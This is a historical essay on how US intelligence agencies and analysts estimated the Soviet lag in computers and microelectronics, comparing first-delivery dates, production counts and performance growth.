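# Western Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Lag in Computers and Microelectronics

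## The Soviet computer industry and the agencies that measured it

From the 1950s until 1991, American intelligence agencies, the Pentagon and a series of review panels estimated how far the Soviet Union trailed the United States in computers and microelectronics, usually in years. A lag in years is the time between a capability's appearance in the leading country and its appearance in the trailing one. The measure requires a stated rule for what counts as appearing, because the dates depend on whether analysts count a computer's announcement, its prototype, its first delivery (when a customer first receives a production unit) or its serial production (the repeated factory manufacture of one model). Analysts now also use years to measure how far China trails the United States in AI chips.

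### The machines and their parts

Analysts of the period sorted computers roughly by size. A mainframe is a large general-purpose machine that handles a whole organisation's records and calculations. IBM's mainframes were the model for this class, and according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), mainframes still accounted for over half of worldwide spending on computers. A minicomputer is smaller and cheaper, and suits a laboratory or the control of a factory process. Supercomputers are the fastest machines of their day, used for work such as energy exploration or missile defence. Analysts usually compared them with the American Cray-1, which reached its first customer in 1976.

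Each of these machines has a processor, which carries out instructions, and a main memory, which holds the programs and data in immediate use. A microprocessor puts the central processing circuits on one chip or a small set of chips. Main memory once consisted of magnetic cores, tiny rings of ferrite threaded on wires. During the 1970s chips replaced them, mainly dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as a small electric charge. The capacity of a DRAM chip rose in regular steps, from 16 to 64 to 256 kilobits, so it became a common measure of progress in chip-making. Magnetic disks hold far more data than main memory and keep it when the power is off, but they are much slower, and a poor disk keeps a fast processor waiting for data. Western engineers told the CIA that poor disks would severely hamper Soviet systems above about 5 million operations a second.

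The more transistors a factory can fit on a chip, and the faster they switch, the more computing a designer gets from a given space and supply of power. A designer without good chips has to wire together more poor ones, which makes the computer slower and less reliable. Soviet engineers relied heavily on "bit-slice" processors, in which each chip handles only a few bits of a number and several chips work side by side. The CIA attributed this to weak fabrication, since a single-chip processor requires better production equipment. Fast circuits can also overheat, which was part of the reason the ES-1060, a large Soviet mainframe, was postponed from one generation of machines to the next. American manufacturers credited much of their high yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, to very long production runs. These runs quickly exposed faulty steps in the process, so a country that made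 few chips was slower to learn how to make them well.

### From the MESM to Ryad

The Soviet computer industry started close behind those of Britain and the United States. The academic specialist Seymour Goodman writes in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (1979) that work on the MESM began in 1948 and that the machine first ran in 1951. It was the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe, one that kept its instructions in memory along with its data. Britain's EDSAC had started running in 1949 and two American machines in 1950.

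Growth after that was slow. Soviet engineers had developed almost two dozen digital models by 1961, but factories had built only a few hundred units of the models that went into serial production. Officials thought of computers as tools for scientific calculation, and for that purpose they favoured analog machines, which represent quantities as voltages or currents. American firms that already sold cash registers and punchcard equipment found a much larger market in business records, but the Soviet Union had no such firms. The M-20, a vacuum-tube computer that the military used, went into production around 1958. Its transistor version followed only in late 1964, after American manufacturers had given up vacuum tubes. Goodman argues that the Soviet military could have had better machines sooner if it had pressed for them, and that some of the early lag was therefore a choice. He had no record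 of the decision and infers this from the military's resources and what it knew of American work.

By the mid-1960s Soviet planners wanted computers for administration, which required an upward-compatible family, a range of models in which any program written for a small machine also runs on the larger ones. Their first attempt, the Ural-10 series of 1965, was hard to program and badly suited to data processing. IBM's System/360, which came out at about the same time, was very successful. In 1967 the Soviet leadership turned to foreign designs. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) describes a resolution from that year that made importing foreign computers part of a plan to expand production. In December a deputy minister announced the Unified System, better known as Ryad. East Germany, already working on its own IBM-compatible machines, pressed for the System/360 design, and the large stock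 of existing IBM software helped decide the choice in its favor.

The first Ryad models arrived in 1972–73. At a Moscow exhibition in May 1973, the partner countries showed six of the seven planned machines, though only three of those were in production. According to Goodman, the Ryad engineers reproduced IBM's architecture and instruction set so that IBM's software would run, but did not duplicate its components or manufacturing methods. Ryad computers were functional equivalents, meaning products that do the same job as a foreign one at about the same performance, whether or not anyone copied the design. A second generation, Ryad-2, followed IBM's System/370 in the late 1970s, and the SM family of minicomputers followed designs from Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment Corporation.

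People still disagree about whether this was wise. Cappiello holds that the 1967 decision crippled original Soviet research and made it dependent on Western progress. Goodman, writing in Ryad's early years, thought it a real improvement on past Soviet performance, though the project took as long as IBM had needed to develop the original. The policy built in some lag, because a functional duplicate cannot come out before its original. It also gave analysts pairs of machines whose dates they could subtract, which is why the CIA considered the SM minicomputers a good basis for comparison. The Elbrus, a Moscow multiprocessor project from which the agency expected the first Soviet supercomputer, was harder to match with a Western machine because it borrowed features from an American Burroughs computer but was considerably more ambitious.

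Goodman and the CIA gave much the same causes for the lag. Under central planning, factories could not respond quickly to design changes or component shortages. Managers had to meet output quotas, so they gave priority to producing processors, then to peripherals such as printers and disk drives, and paid little attention to customers. Because of secrecy, institutes did not know about one another's work and duplicated it. Factories sometimes had to redesign the machines that design institutes gave them. Buyers were left without support. Goodman quotes a Soviet account of an agricultural institute in Uzbekistan that ran a Ryad computer for three years without air conditioning, and whose equipment worked three hours a day against a norm of fifteen. The CIA added that officials feared computers might weaken the state's control of information. Neither Goodman nor the agency tried to estimate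 how many years each cause added to the lag.

### CoCom and the value of lead time

Much of the demand for estimates came from export control. The United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on trade with communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members and had added West Germany and Japan by 1953. No treaty bound the members, and every decision had to be unanimous. CoCom kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with possible military uses. Computers were on the industrial list, which caused most of the argument.

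A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek an exception. Computers dominated these requests, with $168 million approved in 1977, according to *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency of the US Congress. A committee of US departments, advised by the CIA, reviewed requests from both allied countries and American exporters. When CoCom revised its lists, American technical groups compared what the United States, its allies, neutral countries and communist countries could each manufacture, item by item, and considered whether a buyer could learn the technology by taking the product apart. From 1969 Congress also wanted licensing officials to consider foreign availability, meaning whether the target country could get a comparable product elsewhere or make it itself. These reviews therefore required knowledge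 of what Soviet factories could make.

Western interest in the length of the Soviet lag came from military strategy. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, trace it to the early 1950s, when NATO governments accepted that they could not match the Soviet bloc in troops and conventional weapons. In December 1952 the alliance's council gave the quality of its forces priority over their quantity. An advantage in quality lasts only until the other side has the same technology. Wallerstein and Snyder point out that NATO therefore had to keep the Soviet bloc from acquiring its technology while continuing to produce new generations of it.

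Expressing the lead in years suited this way of thinking. Officials could compare the lead with a weapon's development schedule, or ask how much of it a particular sale would give away. They could also put memory chips, disks and software on one scale, although these have no common measure of performance. But the amount of technical change in a year varies by field. Three years may cover a whole generation of products in a field that changes quickly and hardly any change in a slow one.

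### Who made the estimates

Several CIA offices studied Soviet computers, with different questions in mind. The Office of Economic Research, which prepared *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), asked what the industry could do for a planned economy. Its economists looked at output, servicing and use as well as design. They judged Soviet design to be at least a generation behind, and mass production and everyday use to be even worse. They thought that with Western equipment and know-how, Soviet industry might by 1975 produce a computer fit for economic record-keeping, but it would be a copy of one whose production Americans had mastered in 1964.

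The 1985 study came from the Office of Scientific and Weapons Research, which assessed what Soviet weapons could do. Missile defence needs fast processors, and large command systems need fast disks, so a lag in either suggested a limit on Soviet forces. The office worked from information about civilian machines and assumed that military ones were at about the same level, a considerable assumption given how much of the military side was secret. Later that year, *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* (1985), from another part of the CIA, examined a Soviet plan to put as many as 10 million personal computers into schools. For that plan, the supply of machines mattered more than when the best model appeared.

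National Intelligence Estimates were joint judgments of the American intelligence agencies, issued under the Director of Central Intelligence for senior policymakers, who needed a broad view of where the military balance was heading. The summary of the 1983 estimate on Soviet technology, reproduced in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), therefore opens with the role of technology in Soviet military power.

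The Pentagon wanted to protect the American lead. A task force of the Defense Science Board (1976), a panel of advisers from industry and government, concluded that control of design and manufacturing know-how was vital to American technological superiority. The Defense Department later estimated, in studies reported in the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, that access to the controlled technology would save the Soviet military between $500 million and $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion more to match the resulting Soviet advance. Because it was arguing for controls, the department had reason to stress both the value of the lead and how easily it could be lost.

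Bodies outside the executive branch had to weigh security against trade. In 1979 OTA set out to assess the economic, political and military costs and benefits of American trade with communist countries, and it needed to know what Soviet industry could already do unaided. In *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a National Academies panel considered the denial of military technology alongside the economic vitality of non-communist countries and the health of America's own technological base. The panel included company executives and a former head of Pentagon research. Academic specialists such as Goodman mainly wanted to explain why a technology that flourished in one economy did badly in another. He relied on published material and on the few installations Westerners had seen, and he admitted that very little was known about how well the Soviet military used its computers.

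These sources were not fully independent of one another. OTA thanked the CIA and the Defense Department for their help, and its account of Soviet computing in *Western Technology in the Soviet Union* (1979) draws on Goodman's article. Two sources that give the same number may therefore be repeating a single measurement.

### What a number of years leaves open

In 1985 the CIA's estimates of the Soviet lag varied by product, from at least three years for internal memory to more than ten for high-performance magnetic storage, so an average of the two would not describe any actual machine.

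Estimates of the Soviet lag depend on the milestone used. OTA placed the first Soviet stored-program computer less than a year behind its American counterpart, but a table in the same chapter dates the first American computer to 1946 and the first Soviet one to 1952, a lag of six years. The American date matches the ENIAC, which was an electronic computer but not originally a stored-program one. Sources also disagree about when Soviet production began. Goodman dates it to 1953, with a machine called the Strela, while the CIA's economists dated it to 1955. OTA put the start of Soviet production less than a year after the American start, and the CIA put it at least three years after.

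The length of the lag depends on how many machines must be built before a model counts as available. The Minsk factory made a small first batch of the ES-1020, an early Ryad model, and within two months the machines were back at the plant for redesign. A batch of that size might end the lag for a weapons laboratory, which may need only one or two computers, but not for a ministry with thousands of enterprises. In 1985 the CIA believed that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority projects, while ordinary users faced shortages and delays.

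Workers assembled the Ural-2, an early vacuum-tube computer, largely by hand, and the CIA's economists reported that no two were exactly alike, so a standard program would not run on all of them. Reliability also matters, because two computers with the same rated speed can do very different amounts of work in a year if one keeps breaking down. The CIA's 1985 analysts thought that accounting for volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead, but they gave no rule for converting breakdowns into years.

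## Comparing the dates when equivalent products appeared

The most common way to estimate the Soviet lag was to choose an American product, find its Soviet functional equivalent and count the years between their first deliveries. CIA economists made a rough comparison of this kind in 1971. *Soviet Computer Technology*, a CIA assessment from March 1985, applied the method to a whole range of products and stated that its lags were based on the first deliveries of civilian products.

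### The sums in the 1985 assessment

Intel's 8086 and its Soviet equivalent, the K1810, were both 16-bit single-chip microprocessors. For example, the CIA dated the 8086 to 1977 and the K1810 to 1983, which gives a lag of six years.

The six-year figure is imprecise because the dates are in whole years, so the lag could be anything from just over five years to just under seven. Intel actually launched the 8086 in June 1978, which reduces the lag to about five years. The Soviet date is even less certain, because the agency dated each Soviet chip by the year of the earliest reference to it. The true lag may be longer if a catalogue described the chip before customers could get it, or shorter if a factory had been supplying the chip for some time before anyone outside heard of it.

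The K1810 was one of nine Soviet chips that the CIA paired with American originals. The lags ranged from three years, for a copy of the Intel 3002, to seven, and averaged just over five. The agency's overall estimate was four to six years. Three of the Soviet chips dated from 1983, but their lags were four, six and seven years because the American originals dated from 1979, 1977 and 1976. When a factory takes up an old design and a newer one in the same year, the lag is longer for the old one, although the state of the industry is the same. Of these three chips, the K1810 is the most useful for measuring the gap between the two countries' best products, because the CIA regarded single-chip 16-bit processors as the Soviet state of the art.

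The estimates for other products varied much more than this.

| Product | Soviet lag in years, according to the CIA in 1985 | What the analysts compared |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM chips | 3–5 | First production of chips with the same capacity |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 | Nine pairs of chips, with lags of 3 to 7 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 | Six pairs of machines, with lags of 3 to 6 years |
| Magnetic-core memory | about 5 | The diameter of the cores in production |
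| Ryad mainframes | 7–8 | First installation of Ryad-1 and Ryad-2 against IBM's System/360 and System/370 |
| Large software systems | 5–10 | A general judgment, without product pairs |
| High-performance disks | about 10 | Disk drives of the same capacity |
| Tape drives | 18 | The best Soviet-bloc drive of 1984 against an IBM drive of 1966 |

Product-by-product comparison had already been used for military technology. In *Comparisons of Soviet and U.S. Technology*, Perry (1973) measured Soviet progress in turbine engines alone and argued that the same procedure would work in several other fields. The advantage of this method is that each lag refers to specific products. But the lags in the table are hard to compare with one another because the analysts did not always follow their own rule.

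The comparison of tape drives departs most clearly from the stated rule. In 1984 the best drives in the Soviet bloc stored 1,600 bits on an inch of tape. IBM had released comparable equipment in 1966, so the CIA reported a difference of 18 years. But 1984 was the year of the comparison, and the agency gave no date for the first delivery of the Soviet-bloc drive. If factories had started delivering it in 1976, for example, the lag under the rule would be ten years. The 18 years measure the age of the American equivalent of the best current Soviet-bloc product. That is reasonable to measure, but it keeps growing for as long as the follower makes the same model, and it will normally exceed a lag between first deliveries.

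The estimated lag in disk drives depends on whether Bulgarian production is counted. Soviet industry announced a 200-megabyte drive about ten years after IBM introduced its equivalent, but Bulgarian factories had by then been making a comparable drive in small numbers for four years. Bulgaria specialised in disks within the Ryad programme, and Goodman reports that nearly all the Ryad installations open to outsiders used peripherals from several countries. The lag was therefore about six years for a Soviet computer centre that could get a Bulgarian drive, but ten years or more for the Soviet disk industry, since the Soviet date is only that of an announcement.

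The CIA described no pairs of equivalent products for software, but its account of IBM programs in Soviet use suggests where a range of five to ten years could have come from. Soviet installations appeared to be running most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978. The most notable exception was MVS, an operating system for large mainframes that dated from 1974. At the end of 1984, the newest IBM software in general Soviet use was therefore about seven years old, and the Soviets had still not matched MVS after ten years.

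Analysts could also compare core memory without matching pairs of products. Smaller ferrite rings allow more memory in a given area, so the analysts plotted the diameter of the rings in production in each country and read off how much later Soviet factories had reached each size. The comparison of DRAM chips by capacity works the same way. This method avoids having to decide whether one product is a copy of another, but it only works if a single measurement captures most of what matters about the product. Ring diameter probably did so for core memory, but the CIA warned that no such measurement exists for whole computers, because their performance depends on many things, including the job they are doing.

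### Which event to date

Ryad's measured lag behind the IBM System/360 depends on which milestones are compared. IBM announced the System/360 and began producing it in 1964–65. Goodman dates the first official Soviet statement on Ryad to December 1967, detailed specifications for all seven models to 1970, the display of prototypes to 1971, and the announcement that production had begun to January 1972. Comparing the first announcements gives a lag of about three years, while comparing the starts of production gives the CIA's figure of seven or eight. The two lags differ because IBM took about a year to get from announcement to production and the Ryad partners took more than four. An analyst with incomplete information who compared the Soviet announcement with IBM's first deliveries would get a lag of only about two years.

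The lag looks longer if it is measured by when volume production began. According to a CIA memorandum written before 1975, Soviet planners had apparently counted on making 3,000 to 5,000 Ryad machines a year by 1975, but the agency expected them to make a few hundred. IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360 computers by 1970, or several thousand a year. If a model counts as having appeared only when a country makes it in the thousands, Ryad had still not appeared ten years after IBM's first deliveries.

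The date assigned to a family of computers also depends on which model is chosen to represent it. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union and its partners first delivered the original six models of Ryad-2 between 1977 and 1982, starting with the ES-1035, a small machine capable of about 160,000 operations a second, and ending with the ES-1065, which could do about 3 million. A planner who needed only a small computer would date the family five years earlier than one who needed the most powerful model.

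The lag in components also depends on which date is used. Goodman dates the first large-scale commercial use of integrated circuits to an RCA computer of late 1965. The small Soviet Nairi-3 used them in 1968–69, a lag of three or four years. But he adds that Soviet engineers did not use the technology really successfully in a medium-sized computer until 1972–73, which makes the lag about seven years. For 16-bit microprocessors, the six-year lag is based on the K1810, which Soviet factories were making only in small volumes at the end of 1984. Measured by serial production, the lag was already at least seven years by then and still growing. The 64-kilobit DRAM was at an even earlier stage. The CIA thought that Soviet factories had probably been making samples of it since the early 1980s.

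A useful supply sometimes came long after the first product. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, an expensive type that interested weapon designers because it resists radiation. The factory was rated at 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, under 5 per cent of capacity. According to the CIA's information, poor Soviet metals were to blame. Judged by the date of the first working memory, the purchase gave the Soviet Union a modern product within months, but it would have made little difference to a designer who needed memory for a whole class of missiles.

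First delivery is a defensible compromise among these milestones. Unlike an announcement, it requires that a customer receive a working product, and analysts can often date it when they have no production figures. But it understates the lag of a country that delivers a few machines early and then struggles to make more, which is why the CIA thought its figures understated the American lead.

### Choosing the counterpart

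Even accurate dates give the wrong lag if the two products are not equivalent. The Ural-10 and the System/360 were compatible families that both came out around 1965, so an analyst who matched them would find no Soviet lag in mainframes. Goodman argues that the Ural's real counterpart was IBM's 1400 series, an older line of transistor computers that appeared in quantity in 1960–61. The Ural machines were technically much closer to this series, though not close copies of it, and he thinks its success probably prompted the Soviet decision to build the Ural family. This comparison gives a lag of four or five years.

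Goodman's match is the better one because it compares what the machines could do. The System/360's most striking feature was that it was a compatible family, and the Ural-10 shared that feature but not the performance or the suitability for data processing. The example also shows how much judgment goes into a method that looks like plain arithmetic. The lag is zero or five years depending on which IBM computer the Ural is judged to resemble, and the difference does not come from an error in the dates.

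This difficulty is much less of a problem when the product is a copy, because the analyst knows which American date to use and can test the equivalence by running the original's software on the copy. Control Data, an American manufacturer, did this after buying an ES-1040, a Ryad model, in 1975. *Soviet Computers and Cybernetics* (Gilbert, 1980) reports that the company loaded a set of programs written for IBM's 360/40 and that they ran perfectly without changes. The SM-3 and SM-4 minicomputers likewise ran Digital Equipment Corporation's software unmodified.

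Even copies were sometimes hard to match to a Western original. The SM-1 and SM-2 followed the design of a Hewlett-Packard machine but could not run Hewlett-Packard software. The Czechoslovak ES-1021 belonged to the Ryad family but was not compatible with the System/360. The CIA knew that by the early 1980s the SM-4 was a copy of Digital's PDP-11/34A, which gave a lag of four years, but suspected that the original SM-4 had been a copy of the older PDP-11/40, which gave a lag of five. Before Ryad, another Soviet ministry had built two computers, the M-2000 and M-3000, that used the System/360's instruction set, and it announced their production in 1968. Counting them would put the Soviet lag behind the System/360 at three or four years, but Goodman does not count them as a success, because inexperience and inadequate circuits defeated the attempt at compatibility.

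A machine of original design may have no counterpart. The Elbrus-1 organised and addressed its memory much like the Burroughs B-6700. Burroughs first delivered that computer in 1970, and the CIA believed that Soviet factories had been building the Elbrus since 1979, so the lag appears to be nine years. But the Elbrus-1 could reportedly have up to ten processors working together, and Goodman thought it was modelled on a different Burroughs computer, the B7700. One source also told the CIA in 1982 that every Elbrus-1 he knew of had a single processor, except for one that had two. The Elbrus-1 would therefore have three different American counterparts, depending on whether it was matched by its memory design, its planned ten processors or the single processor that most customers got.

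The CIA gave no estimate of the lag for the M-10, another original multiprocessor. Its designer, M. A. Kartsev, published a description in 1979 that gave an average speed of more than 5 million operations a second, and the agency thought it might have been the most powerful computer available in the Soviet Union in the late 1970s. Similarly, the CIA had identified 20 types of Soviet microprocessor, but its dated pairs include only nine of them. An American firm that evaluated one of the others, the K587, had concluded that Soviet engineers could design a microprocessor of their own. An estimate based on copies therefore leaves out some of the best evidence of what Soviet designers could do unaided.

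This method also leaves out products that Soviet industry had not managed to copy, because they have no Soviet date to compare. In 1984 these included several important American products. Tape drives storing 6,250 bits per inch had been in use in the United States since 1973. MVS had been available since 1974, the Cray-1 supercomputer since 1976 and Digital's first 32-bit VAX minicomputer since 1978. Their Soviet equivalents were already 11, ten, eight and six years late. The CIA discussed all four, and its overall figure for supercomputers took the lack of a Soviet Cray-1 equivalent into account. But its lag of four to six years for minicomputers covers only 16-bit models, which Soviet factories could already make. The lag for the 32-bit models replacing them was at least six years.

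A Western product enters the list of pairs only after a Soviet equivalent appears. The products that take longest to match therefore enter last, and until they do, the average lag across completed pairs is too low. Anyone repeating the method can correct for this by also listing the unmatched products, with the number of years since each appeared.

Copying also affects how to interpret the lag. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team would need one to four years to work out the design of an American microprocessor after obtaining it, which could account for much of the total lag of four to six years. The rest of the time went on obtaining the chip, adapting the design to Soviet manufacturing processes and getting a factory to produce it. A short lag in copied chips could therefore reflect quick acquisition as much as strong engineering. This was especially true of software. The CIA pointed out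 that even a novice could start copying a program as soon as someone had obtained it, so a program might be in Soviet use within weeks of its American release even if no Soviet programmer could have written it.

### How a steady lag can go with a growing gap

The same lag in years can correspond to very different gaps in performance. Suppose that American performance doubles every D years and that Soviet machines reach each level L years after American ones. The American machine is then 2^(L/D) times as powerful as the Soviet one at any moment. With a lag of six years and a doubling time of six years, the American machine is twice as powerful. If the doubling time falls to three years and the lag stays at six, the American machine becomes four times as powerful, but an estimate that gave only the lag would not show this change.

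The absolute difference in capacity grows even when the lag in years stays constant. In late 1984 American and Japanese factories were producing 256-kilobit DRAM chips, while the Soviet Union had reached 64 kilobits, at least in samples, a difference of 192 kilobits per chip. A generation later, with 1,024-kilobit chips against 256, the leaders would still be one step and the same number of years ahead, but the difference would be 768 kilobits. Which comparison matters depends on the use. Extra capacity adds little to a missile computer that needs a fixed amount of memory, but it greatly helps a codebreaking agency that can use all the computing power it can get.

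An independent check therefore has to look at performance. In 1975 RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, published such a check by R. Turn and A. E. Nimitz. Goodman ranked it among the few substantial unclassified comparisons of American and Soviet computing for military purposes. In a companion report, *Computers and Strategic Advantage*, Paxson (1975) drew on their work to model the nuclear balance. Based on curves of computing speed and memory size, Paxson assumed that computing power doubled every six years in the United States and every ten in the Soviet Union.

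Paxson did not convert these rates into a lag, but they imply one if the two countries were level in 1950, which is close to the truth. After t years, Soviet machines would have doubled in power t/10 times. American machines would have needed only 0.6t years to do the same, so the Soviet lag would be 0.4t years, growing by almost five months every year. The lag would have been ten years in 1975, with American machines about three times as powerful, and 14 years by 1985, with American machines about five times as powerful.

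Fourteen years is nearly twice the CIA's figure for mainframes in 1985, but the calculation is very sensitive to the growth rates. If Soviet performance had doubled every eight years instead of every ten, the lag in 1985 would have been just under nine years, close to the CIA's estimate. Paxson's rates were round numbers, partly based on projections, and cannot establish which figure is right. They are better evidence of the direction of change, because if Soviet computers improved even slightly more slowly than Western ones, the lag in years would have kept growing.

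Gilbert found a similar difference in pace by counting generations of hardware, from vacuum tubes through transistors to integrated circuits. American generations had lasted five to eight years, and Soviet ones about a decade. By the CIA's dates, however, the lag in mainframes did not widen between the two Ryad families. Ryad-2 followed the System/370 by seven to eight years, just as Ryad-1 had followed the System/360. Copying probably explains much of this, because the Ryad engineers took each new IBM family as their next target, whereas Soviet designers who worked independently in the 1950s and 1960s could fall further behind with each new machine. If so, the policy of 1967 kept the mainframe lag roughly constant.

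Comparisons of performance have their own weaknesses. Soviet publications often gave the SM-4's speed as 800,000 operations a second, almost four times the 215,000 that the CIA thought more realistic, though the lower figure also came from Soviet literature. Processor speed can also be a poor measure of a whole computer's performance. The BESM-6, which Soviet factories built from 1965 to 1977, had a processor about as fast as that of the Control Data 3600, an American machine of similar age, but Goodman reports that slow memory and unreliable peripherals severely reduced its useful performance. Until 1973 the BESM-6 was also at least ten times as powerful as any other computer in Soviet serial production, so an analyst who used the next-best Soviet model for the comparison would have found a performance gap with the United States at least ten times as large.

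### Ranges repeated without their rule

The March 1985 assessment showed where its numbers came from, but similar numbers elsewhere generally appeared without that information. In November of that year another CIA paper, on the Soviet plan to put personal computers into schools, reported that Soviet hardware lagged by "four to 10 years". It attributed the figure to estimates by the Intelligence Community, the collective name for the American intelligence agencies, but gave no milestone or list of products. It also compared the Soviet Union with the West as a whole rather than with the United States.

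In the March assessment, the spread came from differences between products, and the analysts had a fairly definite view of each. Without the list of products, "four to 10 years" looks like uncertainty about a single number, as if the true lag might be seven years, give or take three. The November paper also cited a judgment that the Soviet Union was about eight years behind the West, and noted that this agreed with the agencies' range. The agreement was weak support because any figure between four and ten would have fit.

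The paper's evidence about the Agat, a Soviet personal computer modelled on the Apple II, was more informative about the schools' prospects than the general range. The paper reported that Soviet industry was making the Agat in limited quantities by late 1983, and that Apple had been producing the Apple II series for nine years. Those dates imply a lag of about seven years for the class of computer that the schools were to receive. The paper also gave a Western expert's experience of using the Agat, along with reports that it was unreliable and up to 30 per cent slower than the Apple.

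Two years later, the CIA's *The USSR Confronts the Information Revolution* (1987), a report on a conference of specialists and executives, gave a different range for the lag, "five to 10 years or more", which it attributed to general opinion among Western experts. The estimate now covered information technologies, which included telecommunications and software as well as computers. Goodman took part in the conference, so the report's experts were not independent of the academic literature on which other estimates had drawn.

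The press had been printing a similar range since the Carter administration. When the government refused to let Control Data sell the Soviet Union a Cyber 76, a powerful computer meant for weather forecasting, Time wrote that Western experts put the Soviet lag at three to ten years, depending on the technology, and that the gap was not closing. The magazine did not name the experts or say what dates they had compared. To tell whether the gap was closing, an analyst would have to measure the lag between comparable products in the same way at two different times.

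The estimated Soviet lag was three to ten years under Carter, four to ten in 1985 and five to ten or more in 1987. These ranges are not reliable evidence of a slow Soviet decline, because their scope changed. Between the first and the last, the subject grew from computers to information technologies, and the comparison shifted from a single leading country to the West. Either change could have raised the lower end by a year or two without any change in Soviet performance, for instance by adding telecommunications or by dropping memory chips, which had the shortest lag in the March assessment.

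Looser comparisons could produce larger estimates. *A Chip in the Curtain*, a late-1980s study of Soviet computing, put Soviet computer education at least 10 to 20 years behind the West's. Much of the evidence came from an American exhibition manager, whose Russian friend's son was learning to program at a model school with chalk, pad and pen. The study likened such lessons to American ones of the 1960s and 1970s. The range therefore measures the age of the nearest American equivalent, as the 18 years for tape drives did, but it relies on classroom habits, which are harder to date than a product.

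## Counting machines and adding up computing power

A country can match a foreign computer within a few years and still have very little computing power, because its factories may make only a handful of copies. American analysts therefore also estimated how many computers Soviet factories made, and by 1986 the CIA was studying the Soviet Union's total computing power. An analyst can express either quantity as a share of the American one, but converting that share into a lag in years requires an assumption about how fast the American total was growing.

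### The count of 1971

In July 1971 the CIA's economists estimated that Soviet factories had made about 800 digital computers in 1970, while American factories had made about 16,000. For 1955–69 their totals were 5,200 and 90,000. Soviet output was 5 per cent of American output in 1970 and just under 6 per cent in the earlier period, with no sign that the Soviet Union was catching up in numbers. The value of Soviet output grew by about 21 per cent a year in the late 1960s, but American output was growing almost as fast.

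The economists built up the Soviet total one model at a time. For each model and year, they used either scattered production reports or a list of known installations, whichever gave the larger number. They filled the gaps by interpolating from the plant's estimated capacity and the dates when it started and stopped making the model. Their table lists exactly 100 machines a year for six years in a row for the Nairi-1, a small scientific computer, which looks more like an assumed rate than six separate observations.

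These methods were good enough for the overall comparison. If the economists had missed half of Soviet production, the true share in 1970 would still have been only 10 per cent. The counts for individual models were less reliable. Western visitors to Soviet plants reported that workers assembled computers in batches of about 20. A couple of unreported batches would hardly change a total of several thousand, but they could double the economists' count of 32 for the BESM-6, the only large Soviet computer in production.

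The total also depends on what counts as a computer. The economists included 250 units of the Mir-1, a small scientific machine priced at 50,000 rubles, but noted that Hewlett-Packard's 9100A could do nearly the same job for about $5,000. Hewlett-Packard sold the 9100A as a desktop calculator, so an American count of computers would probably have left it out. The economists described the Nairi models as similar to the Mir-1, and by their figures Nairis made up about 300 of the 800 Soviet computers of 1970. Without the Nairis, the Soviet share that year would have been about 3 per cent instead of 5.

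Weighting each machine by its price partly solves this problem. At 3 million rubles each, the 32 BESM-6s were worth more than twice as much as all 600 Nairi-1s. But Soviet prices were a poor guide to what a machine could do. At the official exchange rate, a ruble was worth slightly more than a dollar, so a Mir-1 would get the same weight as 11 of the Hewlett-Packard calculators.

### Where the machines were

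The economists also had a list of 1,220 Soviet computer installations, equal to about a fifth of all the computers Soviet industry had made by the end of 1970. Research institutes had 601 of them, or 49 per cent. Factories and other production organisations had 314, government offices 168 and educational institutions 115. Only 22 installations, or 2 per cent, were military. The economists argued from this list that Soviet computers were still used mainly for science, since at least 60 per cent of those listed were probably solving scientific problems.

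The economists thought the sample was likely to be representative of civilian use but probably understated the military share because of Soviet secrecy. For example, if they were a tenth as likely to learn of a military installation as a civilian one, the 22 known military installations would represent 220, and the military share would be over 15 per cent. Collecting more reports of the same kind would not correct the figure, because the new reports would miss the same installations. Secrecy may also have lowered the estimate of total production, since known installations were one of the two kinds of evidence used to make it.

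The number of computers made is also an unreliable guide to how much work they did. According to the CIA, new Soviet computers often stood idle for months because the buyer had nobody to program them. For critical work, Soviet scientists kept more spare equipment than Western users would have thought reasonable. The CIA reported in 1985 that Soviet intercontinental missiles carried three computers each, in case one failed, whereas the American Minuteman and MX missiles used one. Because a count of machines includes these backups, it tends to overstate the computing power of the country with the less reliable computers.

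### Production volumes in the 1985 assessment

The CIA's 1985 comparison of first deliveries also included some evidence on volume. An American market research firm estimated that companies in the non-communist world had shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The agency suspected, from fragmentary information, that Soviet output was two to three orders of magnitude lower, which would be between 60,000 and 600,000, or at most 1 per cent of the non-communist total. The lag of four to six years between first deliveries does not show how large this difference in volume was.

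The figures for minicomputers also suggest a Soviet lag, although they are harder to compare. In 1979 the Soviet makers of the SM series had trouble with yield and reliability, and hoped to produce 1,000 machines a year by 1982, mostly SM-3s and SM-4s. A forecast for the Kiev plant in 1981 was higher for the SM-4 alone, but the CIA still thought it modest for the country's main minicomputer series. By the end of 1981, Digital Equipment Corporation had almost 100,000 PDP-11s, the machines on which the SM-3 and SM-4 were based, installed around the world.

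That comparison sets one year of planned Soviet output against about a decade of American sales. Digital sold an average of about 10,000 machines a year, so the Soviet plan for 1982 was a tenth of that. The PDP-11 was only one of several American minicomputer lines, so the true American lead was larger. But factories in six other European communist countries and Cuba also made copies of the PDP-11, which the Soviet figures leave out.

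Counting the largest computers hides the Soviet lag, because the Soviet machines were less powerful. The CIA estimated that Soviet industry had built five to ten Elbrus computers a year since 1979, while Cray Research delivered an average of seven supercomputers a year between 1976 and 1984. But a Soviet brochure rated the largest standard Elbrus-1, with ten processors, at only 12 million operations a second, and the CIA considered that figure optimistic. The agency expected the first Soviet supercomputer to be the unfinished Elbrus-2, which Soviet publications rated at more than 100 million operations a second.

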